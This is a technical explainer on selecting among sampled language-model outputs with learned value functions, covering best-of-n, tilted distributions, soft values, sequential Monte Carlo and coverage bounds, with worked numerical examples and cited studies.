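# Reweighting sampled outputs of language models with learned value functions

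## Sampling several outputs and choosing by estimated value

A language model can give many different answers to the same request, some better than others. Reweighting is a way to get the better ones more often without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When someone uses the model, a program draws several outputs from it, a separately trained value function estimates how good each one is, and the program picks one according to those estimates. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use techniques of this family.

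Suppose a user asks a coding model for a short Python function. In an illustration from *Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024), the model writes three programs from the same request, which differ because it draws each word partly at random. For each program, one of the model's inner layers also supplies an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the request and the program together. A small scorer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. It has about four thousand weights, while the model, Code-LLaMA-7B, has seven billion. Li and colleagues fitted the scorer beforehand on programs whose test results they already had, so it can estimate whether a new program is any good without running it.

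Suppose the three programs score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The simplest rule, called best-of-n, where n is the number of candidates, returns the program with the highest score, here the second, and discards the others. Reweighting in the full sense draws one of the three at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the score and β, the temperature, sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. With β at 0.1, the programs have probabilities of about 3.5%, 70.5% and 26%. With β at 1, the probabilities are about 28%, 38% and 34%, so the scores have little effect. As β approaches 0, the draw approaches best-of-n.

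### States, actions and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act from rewards. A state is the situation in which the system must act, which for a language model is the text so far. An action is what the model outputs next. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, and the frozen language model is the base policy. The reward is the score that defines success, such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

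The value function V(s) is the expected total future reward from state s when a given policy continues from there. Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking action a in state s and then following that policy. If a model solves a mathematics problem in 30% of its attempts, V is 0.30 at the start. Suppose half of its attempts open with a sensible first line, and 55% of those reach the right answer, while the other half open with a bad line, and only 5% of those do. The two lines have Q values of 0.55 and 0.05, and their average, weighted by how often the model writes each, is 0.30. A selector that always picks the sensible line raises the chance of success to 0.55, although the base policy still writes everything that follows.

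For text, Q and V are nearly the same. Adding a line to a document always produces the same next state, the longer document. As Lambert points out, Q is then the immediate reward plus the V of the next state (with no discount on later rewards, the usual choice for language models). A network that scores unfinished text can therefore also score possible next steps.

A reward model scores the quality of a finished response to a prompt, while a value function predicts the final reward from a response that may be unfinished. A reward model that is accurate on finished responses can be unreliable on unfinished ones. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained an ordinary reward model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, to pick the better of two responses. It was right 90.3% of the time when given both responses in full, but only 52.0% of the time, close to chance,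 when given the first half of each. Adding training terms that pushed the score at every token towards the final score raised accuracy on the half responses to 74.3% without reducing accuracy on full ones.

The value of a partial output also depends on the policy that will complete it. A half-written proof has a higher value if a strong model will finish it than if a weak one will. A value function trained on one model's continuations may therefore be inaccurate for another model's.

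When the task consists of one completion followed by one reward, the completion's Q value equals its reward, because nothing remains to forecast. Researchers call this the bandit case, after the slot machine, where each pull is independent of the others. Many methods for learning from human preferences treat every prompt this way, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. They also show that comparisons between pairs of responses can reveal only differences in reward, not its absolute level. Differences are enough for choosing among candidates, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the choice unchanged.

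In longer tasks, an action's immediate reward can differ from its value. Clicking on a search box and clicking on an advertisement both earn an agent no immediate reward, but a Q function can distinguish them if it has learned which click tends to lead to a finished task.

### Tokens, completions and agent actions

Candidates can vary in size. The smallest is a token, a word or fragment of a word, which is the unit in which language models produce text. Choosing among tokens requires a value function that can score unfinished text, and the choice must be made at every step of generation. As a compromise, some systems choose among blocks of several tokens. A candidate can also be a whole completion, as in the three programs above. The value function can then score the finished text, but the program has to generate every discarded completion in full.

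The third size is an agent's action, such as a click, a command or a message, after which the environment responds and the agent must act again. In *Best-of-Q* (2026), a frozen vision-language model proposes several actions, and a lightweight Q function trained on previously collected data ranks them. A system can discard a bad program and sample another, but Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* that an agent's action may change its environment, so the system cannot simply discard a flawed attempt and try again. The selector therefore has to judge an action before its effects are visible.

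Scoring every possible action and taking the best is conceivable for single tokens, because a typical vocabulary has some 50,000 entries. It is infeasible for longer actions. An action of 20 tokens, for example, has 50,000^20 possibilities, or roughly 10^94. Sampling from the base policy gives a handful of mostly sensible actions, and the value function scores only those.

Reinforcement learning researchers faced a smaller version of the same problem before large language models existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues (2015) worked on tasks with up to a million actions, where running a neural network on each one before every move took too much computation. Their system made a rough guess at a good action, looked up the nearest real actions, and chose the one with the highest Q value. Considering only 5% or 10% of the actions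 worked about as well as considering all of them. Newer methods are still compared with this one, for example in *Breaking the Grid* (2026). Unlike reweighting, it trained the proposer along with the scorer and had a list of actions to search. For language models, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had models of the GPT-3 family write 100 solutions to each school-level problem and trained a second model, the verifier, to pick one. This improved on fine-tuning alone by about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size would. Their preferred verifier made a prediction after every token, and they described it as a token-level value function. Reranking by human preference began slightly earlier. Cobbe and colleagues cite 2020 work by Nichols and others, who sampled story continuations and ranked them with a model trained on the preferences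 of human workers.

### What the method needs, compared with fine-tuning

The usual way to make a model better at a task is to fine-tune it, which means training its weights further to increase the reward. The model can imitate good samples, learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, or undergo full reinforcement learning. All of these methods require access to the weights and enough computing power to update them, but the fine-tuned model then needs to generate only one output per request.

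Reweighting requires less computation than fine-tuning during training but more during use. Li and colleagues trained their scorer in a few seconds, while even a lightweight form of fine-tuning took several hours. But the model must then generate n samples for every answer. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that generating more candidates raises the expected reward, but each extra candidate raises it by less than the one before. Response time need not grow in proportion to n, because the candidates can be generated in parallel. Scoring the candidates takes further computation, which is negligible for a linear scorer. A reward model that is itself a large language model has to read every candidate, which by Li and colleagues' estimate doubles the computation.

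The method differs from others in the access to the model it requires. A scorer that reads text needs only samples from the model, which anyone can buy through an API, the interface companies use to rent out models whose weights they keep private. A scorer that reads embeddings needs those too, though Li and colleagues also got a modest gain on a rented OpenAI model by using embeddings from a different, open model.

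This method is useful to people who want to steer or oversee a model they cannot retrain, such as an outside safety researcher or a hospital that rents a general-purpose model. They can build their own standard into the value function, replace it when the standard changes, and keep a record of every candidate and its score for inspection. However, selection does not change the underlying model, so anyone who calls it without the selector gets its original behaviour. The selector can also only choose from outputs that the model generates.

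### Two separate causes of failure

A wrong final output can come about in two ways. Perhaps none of the n candidates was good. Or a good one was there and the selector passed it over. Candidate recall is the share of decisions with at least one good candidate among the n. Selection accuracy is the share of those decisions in which the selector picks a good one. Since the output must be one of the candidates, the overall rate of success is exactly the product:

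success = candidate recall × selection accuracy

When each task involves a single decision, candidate recall equals pass@n, the success rate that a perfect judge would reach on the same samples. Measuring it requires the true grades, so it can be computed afterwards but not during use.

Yang and colleagues gave 100 competitive programming tasks to the model GLM-5 and sampled three programs for each. The same model then read the three and chose one to submit. Hidden tests showed that 88 tasks had at least one correct program, but only 55 submissions were correct. The 55% success rate is the product of 88% recall and 62.5% selection accuracy. A single attempt per task, without selection, solved 66 tasks, so sampling three programs and choosing among them gave a worse result.

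In 27 of the 33 lost tasks, the judging stage returned no usable choice. It only occasionally preferred a wrong program. When Yang and colleagues replayed the same candidates and kept the first non-empty program wherever the judge gave no answer, 78 submissions were correct. When they dropped the judge and took the program that passed the most of the example tests printed with each task, 87 were correct.

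*GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two quantities for agents that answer questions about data tables by writing Python. Four agents work on each question. A language model then compares their results in pairs and either accepts a finalist or rejects them all. Of 263 decisions, 204 included a correct candidate, and the selector chose a correct one in 176 of those. The selectors in both studies are prompted judges or simple rules, not learned value functions, but the same arithmetic applies to any selector.

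| Candidates and selector | Candidate recall | Selection accuracy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, model as judge | 88% | 62.5% | 55% |
| GLM-5, judge with fallback to first program | 88% | 88.6% | 78% |
| GLM-5, most example tests passed | 88% | 98.9% | 87% |
| GRACE, paired comparison and final check | 77.6% | 86.3% | 66.9% |
| GRACE, random pick | 77.6% | 81% | 62.9% |

The last row shows why selection accuracy can mislead on its own. The selector's accuracy was 86.3%, but picking at random from the same candidates gives 81% because most of them were correct, so the selector added only about five points. It also rejected the whole set in only 6 of the 59 decisions where every candidate was wrong. This low rejection rate matters more than the 86.3% accuracy for anyone who hopes to use a selector as a safeguard.

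More samples, more varied prompts or a stronger base policy can raise recall, but only a better selector can raise selection accuracy. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the example of a selector that finds the right candidate 88% of the time when there is one, so no number of samples can raise success above 88%. Extra samples can even lower success, because each wrong one is another that the selector might choose. Selection errors accounted for most of GLM-5's missing points. For the web agents in *Best-of-Q*, the main problem was recall, because the model often proposed no workable action to select.

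## The probability distribution that reweighting produces

Sampling n candidates from a language model and picking one with probability proportional to exp(Q/β) produces a new probability distribution over outputs. When n is large, an output's probability under this distribution is approximately proportional to its probability under the original model multiplied by exp(Q/β).

### The limit as n grows

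Write p0(a|x) for the probability that the base policy answers the input x with the output a. Li and colleagues proved that as n grows, the probability that reweighting returns a approaches

p0(a|x) · exp(Q(x, a)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(Q/β) over everything the base policy might output. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call the result a tilted distribution.

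The proof is short. For a given set of candidates, the chance of returning a is the total weight of the copies of a, divided by the total weight of all the candidates. Dividing both totals by n turns this into

(share of candidates equal to a) · exp(Q(x, a)/β) / (average of exp(Q/β) over the candidates)

As the number of candidates grows, the share gets closer to p0(a|x) and the average gets closer to Z, by the law of large numbers. Reweighting therefore approaches this limit for any score Q, even one that is inaccurate or isn't a value function.

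The same distribution solves an optimisation problem. Suppose someone wants a policy π that earns high scores but stays close to the base policy. A standard way to express this is to maximise

(average Q under π) − β · KL(π‖p0)

The KL divergence, KL(π‖p0), measures how far π has moved from the base policy p0. It is the average of log(π/p0) over outputs drawn from π, and it is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the tilted distribution is the best choice of π. For every π, the quantity to maximise equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from the tilted distribution. Because β log Z is the same for every π, the maximum comes where that divergence is zero, which is when π is the tilted distribution.

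Reinforcement learning for language models usually has the same objective, with the reward in place of Q. So if the scores and β are the same, reweighting enough candidates and training the model's weights have the same target policy.

### An example with three possible answers

Suppose a base policy can give only three answers to a question: a common one with probability 0.90 and value 0, an uncommon one with probability 0.09 and value 0.5, and a rare one with probability 0.01 and value 1. With β = 0.25, exp(Q/β) is 1, 7.4 and 54.6 respectively. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.90, 0.665 and 0.546, which sum to Z = 2.11. Dividing by Z gives limiting probabilities of about 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. The rare answer is now 26 times as likely as under the base policy, but the common answer is still the most probable despite its value of 0.

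| Policy (β = 0.25) | Common | Uncommon | Rare | Average value | KL from base (nats) | Value − β·KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0 | 0.055 |
| Reweighting, n = 4 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.149 | 0.11 | 0.122 |
| Reweighting, n = 30 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.317 | 0.56 | 0.178 |
| Reweighting, limit | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.416 | 0.92 | 0.187 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.192 | 0.22 | 0.137 |
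| Best-of-30 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.609 | 2.15 | 0.072 |

Four candidates are far too few to reach the limit. They include the rare answer only 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% of the time, so no selector can return it more often than that. Reweighting returns it 3.6% of the time. At least 30 candidates are necessary to make 26% possible. With n = 30 candidates, reweighting returns the rare answer only 15% of the time, because it sometimes picks another answer when the rare one is present. These figures follow from an exact formula in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which calls this procedure soft best-of-n and shows that its divergence from the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

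The last column of the table gives the quantity that the tilted distribution maximises. With four candidates, best-of-n scores higher on it than reweighting does, because good answers are scarce and reweighting's random draw sometimes misses them. With 30 candidates, reweighting scores higher, because best-of-n almost never returns the common answer and the resulting large divergence lowers its score.

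Li and colleagues compare reweighting with rejection sampling, an older method that draws from the tilted distribution exactly. It requires a number M at least as large as exp(Q/β) for every possible output. The program draws an output, keeps it with probability exp(Q/β)/M, and otherwise discards it and draws again. In the example, M can be 54.6. The program then keeps the rare answer whenever it draws it, the uncommon one 13.5% of the time, and the common one 1.8% of the time.

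This takes M/Z draws on average, or about 26 here. (Li and colleagues give the simpler figure M, which is too high in this case.) The number varies a lot, and about 2% of requests would take more than 100 draws. As β falls towards 0, the average rises towards 100, which is 1 divided by the rare answer's probability. Reweighting fixes n in advance, so the model can generate all the candidates in parallel, but the distribution is only approximately right.

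### How far best-of-n moves from the base policy

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, not their size. In the example, raising the uncommon answer's value from 0.5 to 0.9 would leave both best-of-n rows of probabilities unchanged. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the full distribution when no two outputs have equal scores. Let F(a) be the probability that one sample from the base policy scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than a exactly when all n candidates do, which has probability F(a)ⁿ. Best-of-n therefore returns a with probability F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ.

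Many papers state the KL divergence of this distribution from the base policy as

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by replacing each output with its percentile u in the base policy's ranking of scores and assuming that u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The highest of n such percentiles has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. At n = 48, the number of candidates Li and colleagues drew from GPT-3.5, the result is about 2.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A typical chosen output is about 18 times as likely under best-of-48 as under the base policy, since e^2.9 is about 18. The value grows slowly with n, reaching only 5.9 nats at 1,000 candidates.

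Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be much smaller. With two equally likely outputs, the divergence can be at most log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which a policy reaches by always returning the better one. But the formula keeps growing with n. In the three-answer example, the formula gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4, about three times the true value of 0.22.

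The bound is close to the true divergence when duplicates among the n candidates are unlikely, and loose when n is large enough for the best output to appear many times. If no output has a probability above δ, the bound exceeds the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Long completions are almost never sampled twice, so the bound is a good approximation for them if their scores are distinct. It can be far off for single tokens or an agent's clicks, where a few options have most of the probability. It is also loose for pass-or-fail scores if ties are broken at random. In that case, if a fraction p of the base policy's outputs pass, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/p), however large n is.

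The same paper shows that best-of-n can beat a single sample from the base policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the selector's own scores. This limit is 80% for four candidates and 98% for 48.

For a given divergence, best-of-n does not generally reach the highest possible average value. In the example, a tilted distribution with β near 0.18 moves as far from the base policy as best-of-30 does, but its average value is 0.67, while that of best-of-30 is 0.61. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* reports a similar shortfall in a three-output example, where best-of-n stays clearly below the optimum until n reaches about 50. Both examples are artificial and have very few outputs. Beirami and colleagues cite later work by Gui and others, who found the shortfall small when every output is very unlikely, as it is for long text.

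### The right value for an unfinished sequence

When a program reweights one token at a time, the weight of each token must take account of everything that could follow it.

The target is still the tilted distribution over whole sequences, p0 · exp(reward/β) / Z. To find its probability for the next token, add up the tilted probabilities of all the sequences that begin with the text so far and that token. The result is proportional to the base policy's probability for the token, times the average of exp(reward/β) over the base policy's continuations. Writing that average as exp(V/β) gives the soft value:

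V = β · log E[exp(reward/β)]

Here E is the average over continuations. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a value function to estimate this quantity. Some papers leave out the factor β, and others use β for its inverse.

Several decoding methods use the plain average reward, E[reward], instead. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a scorer to predict the average reward if the base policy finishes the text, and weight each token by the exponential of that prediction. They prove that this weighting is optimal when the objective is the expected gain from choosing the next token minus a penalty for changing that token's distribution. They also note that this per-token problem is more restrictive than the whole-sequence one. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*,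 use the same weights but present them as the solution of the whole-sequence problem. Zhou and colleagues show by counterexample that these weights do not solve that problem in general.

Weighting by mean reward and weighting by soft values can favor different tokens. For example, suppose the base policy assigns equal probability to two tokens, one risky and one safe. After the risky token, the base policy's continuations receive a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. After the safe token, the reward is always 0.2. The mean rewards are therefore 0.1 and 0.2, and with β at 0.25, weighting by the mean gives the safe token a probability of 60%. The soft value of the risky token is 0.25 · log(0.1 · e⁴ + 0.9), or about 0.46, and that of the safe token is still 0.2. Weighting by soft values therefore gives the risky token a probability of 74%.

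The risky token's soft value is higher than its 10% chance of success under the base policy because the soft value assumes that later steps are reweighted too. At β = 0.25, that reweighting raises the chance of success to 86%, and subtracting the penalty for moving away from the base policy leaves a value of 0.46. Over the whole sequence, the soft rule scores 0.36 on the objective, value minus β times divergence, while the mean rule scores 0.30. If the program reweighted only this token and the base policy wrote the rest, the value of the risky token would be only 0.1, and the mean would be the right value to use. The right value therefore depends on whether later steps are reweighted, as well as on the model that continues the text.

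The gap between the two values grows as β falls and as the rewards of the continuations become more varied. For pass-or-fail rewards, the two rules always rank tokens in the same order, because the soft value depends only on the chance of passing and rises with it, but they differ in how strongly they favor the better token. If two tokens lead to success 20% and 10% of the time, the soft rule multiplies the odds of the first against the second by a factor that approaches 2, the ratio of their chances, as β approaches 0. The mean rule multiplies those odds by exp(0.1/β), which is already 148 at a β of 0.02 and grows without limit as β falls. With a low β, the mean rule therefore moves much further from the base policy than the whole-sequence optimum does. Correcting this requires no retraining, because a program can compute the soft value from an estimated chance of passing, p, using E[exp(reward/β)]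 = 1 − p + p · exp(1/β).

Measurements by Zhou and colleagues on mathematics problems, where answers are right or wrong, fit this analysis. With Llama 3.1 8B (2024) as the base policy on the MATH benchmark, their method, *Q♯*, solved 46.7% of problems at a divergence of 8.7 nats. Mean-based weighting solved 45.3% at 26.8 nats, about three times the divergence. The methods differ in more than their choice of value, however, because *Q♯* also trains on outputs from its own steered policy and uses a different loss function.

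The simple formula for soft values is exact for text, but an agent's environment may respond unpredictably. The exact calculation then takes an ordinary average of the next state's soft value over the possible responses, because the agent cannot choose among them. Hwang and colleagues instead treat the environment's responses as part of the base policy, so their target distribution gives extra weight to trajectories in which the environment happened to respond favourably.

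### Sequential Monte Carlo

For steps longer than a token, such as a line of reasoning or an agent's action, the program can only sample. Sequential Monte Carlo, a family of statistical methods that predates language models, extends reweighting to this case. It keeps n partial trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of steps taken so far, and repeats these operations:

1. The base policy extends each trajectory by one step.
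2. The program multiplies each trajectory's weight by exp((V_new − V_old)/β), where V_old and V_new are its values before and after the step. Any reward already earned along the way counts as well.
3. When the weights have become too uneven, the program resamples. It draws n trajectories from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights, and then makes all the weights equal.

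Resampling copies promising trajectories and drops poor ones. After the last step, the program replaces the value with the actual reward and draws one trajectory with probability proportional to its final weight.

In the two-token example, suppose n is 4 and two trajectories begin with each token. Their weights are proportional to 6.4 for the risky token and 2.2 for the safe one, so resampling leaves about three risky trajectories and one safe one on average. If the split is exactly three to one and the base policy finishes all four, the chance that at least one risky trajectory succeeds is 27%, compared with 19% if the program had kept the original two risky trajectories. A successful risky trajectory gets a weight of 8.6, a failed one 0.16 and the safe one 1. If all three risky trajectories fail, the program returns the safe one about two times in three.

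*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the advantage of resampling during generation with book reviews that must be positive. Reweighting whole reviews means finishing every negative one before discarding it. With resampling, the program can drop a review that starts badly and use the computation to continue copies of a better start. Without resampling, the method reduces to ordinary reweighting of complete outputs, because the intermediate values cancel when the weight updates are multiplied together. Only the final reward and the starting value remain, and the starting value doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for every trajectory.

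This cancellation also explains why the method approaches the right distribution as n grows. By the law of large numbers, the weighted set at each step increasingly approximates the base policy's distribution over partial trajectories, tilted by exp(V/β). The next update divides out the old value before applying the new one, so, as Zhao and colleagues note, errors in intermediate values do not change the final target distribution, provided that the last weight uses the true reward. Poor values do cause resampling to discard good trajectories. Weighting tokens one at a time has no such correction, so a wrong value changes the distribution even with unlimited computation.

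Hwang and colleagues rely on this tolerance when they train their value function on average returns, which are easier to learn than soft values. In their experiments, they add a final best-of-n step by keeping the trajectory with the highest total reward instead of drawing one at random.

Resampling too often reduces variety, since copies of the same trajectory share the same past. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) uses a common rule, which is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. The effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after scaling the weights to add up to 1. Four equal weights give an effective sample size of 4, while weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.9. The same paper restores variety after resampling by proposing changes to the copied trajectories and accepting some of them at random.

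The proposals can also come from a different model, if the program corrects the weights by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) uses this correction to approximate a large model's tilted distribution with reasoning steps from a smaller, faster one. The large model only has to compute the probability of each proposed step, which takes much less time than generating it.

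Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, tested whether more accurate value functions bring sequential Monte Carlo closer to its target. They first built a task with a known answer, in which they steered a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, from one prompt's outputs towards another's. With 32 trajectories, less accurate value functions gave results further from the target, as their theory predicts. On ten problems from a mathematics benchmark, however, making the value function's scores sharper increased the estimated distance from the target but often made the answers more accurate. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong partial solutions but also some kinds of correct ones. Losing those correct solutions is an error if the aim is to reproduce the whole tilted distribution, but it doesn't matter to a user who needs only one correct answer.

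## How many samples are needed when good outputs are rare

If each sample from the base policy is good with probability p, independently of the others, then all n samples are bad with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is good is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent sample for a prompt is good with probability p, then n samples include at least one good output with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is the expected candidate recall for that prompt, and no selector can return a good output more often than this. At p = 0.01, 48 samples include a good output 38% of the time. At p = 0.001, they do so only 4.7% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 samples.

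| Chance that one sample is good | At least one good in 4 | In 48 | In 1,000 | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 34% | 99.4% | nearly 100% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 38% | nearly 100% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 0.04% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

If each sample has a small probability p of being good, 1/p samples give about a 63% chance of at least one good output, and 3/p samples give about 95%. When good outputs are ten times rarer, reaching the same chance takes ten times as many samples.

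The formula also implies that a run of failures doesn't prove the model is incapable of a good output. If 1,000 samples contain no good output, p could still be as high as 0.003, because a model with that p fails a thousand times in a row about 5% of the time.

A model's average success rate on a benchmark is not enough to predict its recall. Suppose two models each solve 10% of problems with one sample. The first has a probability p = 0.1 of solving any problem with each sample, while the second always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. With 48 samples per problem, the first model's recall is 99.4%, while the second's remains 10%.

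### Coverage over a set of prompts

Theorists use the word coverage for how much probability a base policy gives to good outputs, and they have several ways of measuring it over many prompts. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define response coverage as

C = average over prompts of 1/p

where p is the probability that one sample earns the highest reward possible on that prompt. Since 1/p is the average number of samples up to the first such output, a lower C is better. Best-of-n fails to return a best output at most C/n of the time, because (1 − p)^n is never more than 1/(np). About C/ε samples per prompt therefore keep the average failure rate below ε.

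A few hard prompts can dominate this average. Take 99 prompts with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.0001. The easy prompts contribute 2 each and the hard one contributes 10,000, so C is about 102. The bound guarantees an average failure rate below 5% with about 2,040 samples per prompt, but five are enough to bring the rate to 4.1%, and best-of-48 solves about 99% of the prompts. The large C is informative only if the hard prompt matters. For example, reducing the average failure rate to 0.1% takes about 23,000 samples per prompt if every prompt gets the same number.

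Sometimes the bound gives no information. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, C is infinite, yet the average failure rate is exactly 1/(n + 1), or 9% with ten samples and 1% with a hundred. The failure rate shrinks exponentially with n on a single prompt, but more slowly over a mixture of prompts because those that remain unsolved are the hardest ones.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines the coverage profile, which compares the base policy with a better policy, the comparator. The profile, Cov_M, is the probability that an output drawn from the comparator for a random prompt is at least M times as likely under the comparator as under the base policy. It avoids the problem of the dominating prompt because it keeps the whole distribution of the ratio between the two probabilities instead of its average.

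Suppose the comparator returns only good outputs, in the same proportions as the base policy produces them. The ratio is then 1/p for every good output, so Cov_M is the share of prompts on which p is 1/M or less. In the example with 100 prompts, Cov_3 is 1%.

Chen and colleagues prove two results about best-of-n with this measure, both for a selector that sees the true reward. The first is that good coverage is sufficient. With rewards between 0 and 1, if Cov_M is at most 1/2 and

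n ≥ 2M · log(1/ε)

then the average reward of best-of-n falls short of the comparator's by at most Cov_M + ε. In the 100-prompt example, setting M = 3 and ε = 0.04 gives a guarantee of no more than 5% failures from 20 samples. That is still four times as many as necessary, but far better than 2,040.

The second result is that coverage is necessary, in a limited sense. For any base policy, any comparator and any n of at least 2, there is some pass-or-fail reward on which best-of-n falls short of the comparator by at least half of Cov_2n. The proof constructs a reward that counts an output as good only if the comparator is at least 2n times as likely as the base policy to produce it. If the comparator produces such outputs with probability q on some prompt, one sample from the base policy is good with probability at most q/(2n), and at least one of n samples is good with probability at most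 q/2. The shortfall on that prompt is therefore at least q/2, and averaging over prompts gives the result.

This reward is a worst case, chosen to expose whatever the base policy lacks. On a real task, poor coverage of a particular comparator may be harmless. If the comparator writes its programs with German comments and the base policy never does, the ratios will be enormous, even though both policies' programs may pass the same tests. When a checker exists, p is more useful, and sampling can estimate it unless it is very small. The profile is harder to estimate because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it requires the comparator's probabilities, which are unknown when the comparator is the process that generated the training data.

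The KL divergence from the comparator to the base policy gives an upper bound on the profile, but a crude one:

Cov_M ≤ KL / (log M − 1 + 1/M)

With a divergence of 10 nats, M must be about 10^44 to bring this bound down to 10%. Divergence usually adds up from token to token, so under this bound best-of-n would need impractically many samples for long outputs. Chen and colleagues tested this with small transformers that had to find paths through layered graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. The divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to the path's length, but the coverage profile did not get worse.

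The design of the task explains the difference. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was valid, and the model learned it quickly. In another 5%, the comparator chose among many valid paths by a rule too hard for the model to learn from its data. Longer paths made the model's probabilities less accurate on those graphs, which raised the divergence, but did not increase the number of hard graphs. The same may not be true of tasks where every extra step adds a chance of error on every prompt.

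A second experiment with the same kind of graphs trained a model on a mixture of two classes, which made up 90% and 10% of the data and required opposite choices. The model could not tell the classes apart. Its divergence fell throughout training, but its coverage improved and then worsened, because it could lower its average loss by giving more probability to the common class's path. A model that gives the rarer class's path a probability of 0.5 needs five samples for a 95% chance of producing it, and one that gives it 0.1 needs 29. A model with lower divergence can therefore need more samples to produce a good output.

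These sample counts assume an accurate scorer. For an imperfect one, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound with two terms. The term for missing good outputs shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the term for the scorer's errors grows with the square root of n.

### Several decisions in a row

An agent working through a website needs a good candidate at every step. If one bad step ruins the task, the success rate is at most the product of the recalls at each step, with each recall measured over the tasks that have gone well so far. With 90% recall at each of ten steps, the success rate is at most 0.9^10, or about 35%, even if the selector never makes a mistake.

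Sampling more candidates at each step helps a lot. If each sample has probability p = 0.1 of being good, 22 samples per step give about 90% recall and 44 give about 99%. Over ten steps, this doubling raises the product of the per-step recalls from 35% to 91%. Keeping the total chance of a miss below ε over H steps takes about log(H/ε)/p samples per step, so the number per step grows only logarithmically with H.

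Sampling whole trajectories is far less efficient. If a trajectory needs ten good steps, each with a probability of 0.1, only one in ten billion is good, and a 95% chance of seeing one takes about 30 billion trajectories. Selecting at every step gives a 91% chance with 440 candidate actions in total, but only if the value function can recognise a good step before the task is finished. Huang and colleagues (2026) cite a theorem by Liu and others that shows a similar contrast. In a tree-shaped model of reasoning, the number of reward queries needed grows exponentially with the depth of the tree if the learner gets no hints, but only polynomially if it gets them.

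The product underestimates the success rate when an agent can recover. Suppose a step without a good candidate only wastes a turn, as when a search returns nothing useful. At the same 90% recall, an agent that needs ten good steps then succeeds 89% of the time with twelve turns and 99.8% with fifteen.

The figure of 35% is also too pessimistic if the misses are concentrated in a few tasks, because it assumes that misses at different steps are independent. If a tenth of the tasks never offer a good candidate and the rest always do, the average recall at each step and the success rate are both 90%.

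Some mistakes, however, are permanent, such as sending a message or deleting a file. A mistake can also leave the agent in an unfamiliar state where good actions are rarer than before, so spare turns help less than the calculation suggests. How much recovery helps therefore depends on the environment, and measurements of recall in real agents are more informative than either calculation.

### How training can lose the best output

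Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning also begins with samples. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind the widely used PPO and GRPO methods, draws outputs from the current policy and adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. With pass-or-fail rewards, a batch with no correct outputs provides no signal. If the probability p of a correct output is 0.001, only 0.8% of batches of eight contain one.

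Training has an advantage over selection because its gains accumulate. If early successes raise the probability p of sampling a good output from 0.001 to 0.01, the next success takes 100 samples on average instead of 1,000. Training on easy prompts may also raise p on hard ones. Selection alone leaves p unchanged, however many times the same prompt is repeated.

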